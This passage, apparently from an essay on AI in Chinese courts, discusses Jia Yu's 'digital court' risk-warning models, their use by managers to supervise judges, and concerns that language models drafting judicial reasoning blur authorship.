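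The opinion also lets court managers use AI output for reference when they supervise judges. Jia Yu, then president of the Shanghai High People's Court, gave supervision a large role in *论数字法院* ("On digital courts", 2024). Jia presents the digital court as a step beyond the smart court. The digital court's main tool is a model for a particular situation. Court staff break case records down into data, build a model that searches for a pattern, and embed it in the system that judges use.

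For example, a court worried about sham lawsuits might extract the lender's name, the amount and the date from every loan case. The model could then look for lenders who file unusually many similar claims, and a judge who opened another claim from one of them would see a warning. The judge could still decide for the lender, but the judge's superiors would be able to see from the same records who had ignored a warning.

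Jia lists five uses for such models: handling cases, supervision, public services, social governance and court administration. Within the court, the models are meant to check the quality of work and warn of risks continuously. Jia also sets three principles for every stage of development: the judge must keep the central position, judicial data must be secure, and the models and algorithms must be reliable. The first principle protects judges from being replaced by software but does little to protect them from managers who use software to monitor them.

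Jia says the applications should develop from the bottom up. If that means judges propose the patterns and engineers build the models, it would be a practical way to combine Wang's two kinds of knowledge, and it would give judges some influence over what the system classifies as a risk.

Language models make the limits in the 2022 opinion harder to apply. Lei (2025), in *Is There Still Room for the Application of Legal Methodology*, considers the worry that using these models to decide court cases would leave no room for legal method, the techniques lawyers use to interpret rules and justify decisions. The tools of 2018 mostly found documents and flagged errors, so the judge still had to work out the reasons. A language model can write the reasons too. Under the opinion, its draft would be for reference only, but readers of the signed judgment could not easily tell how much of the reasoning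 was the judge's own.
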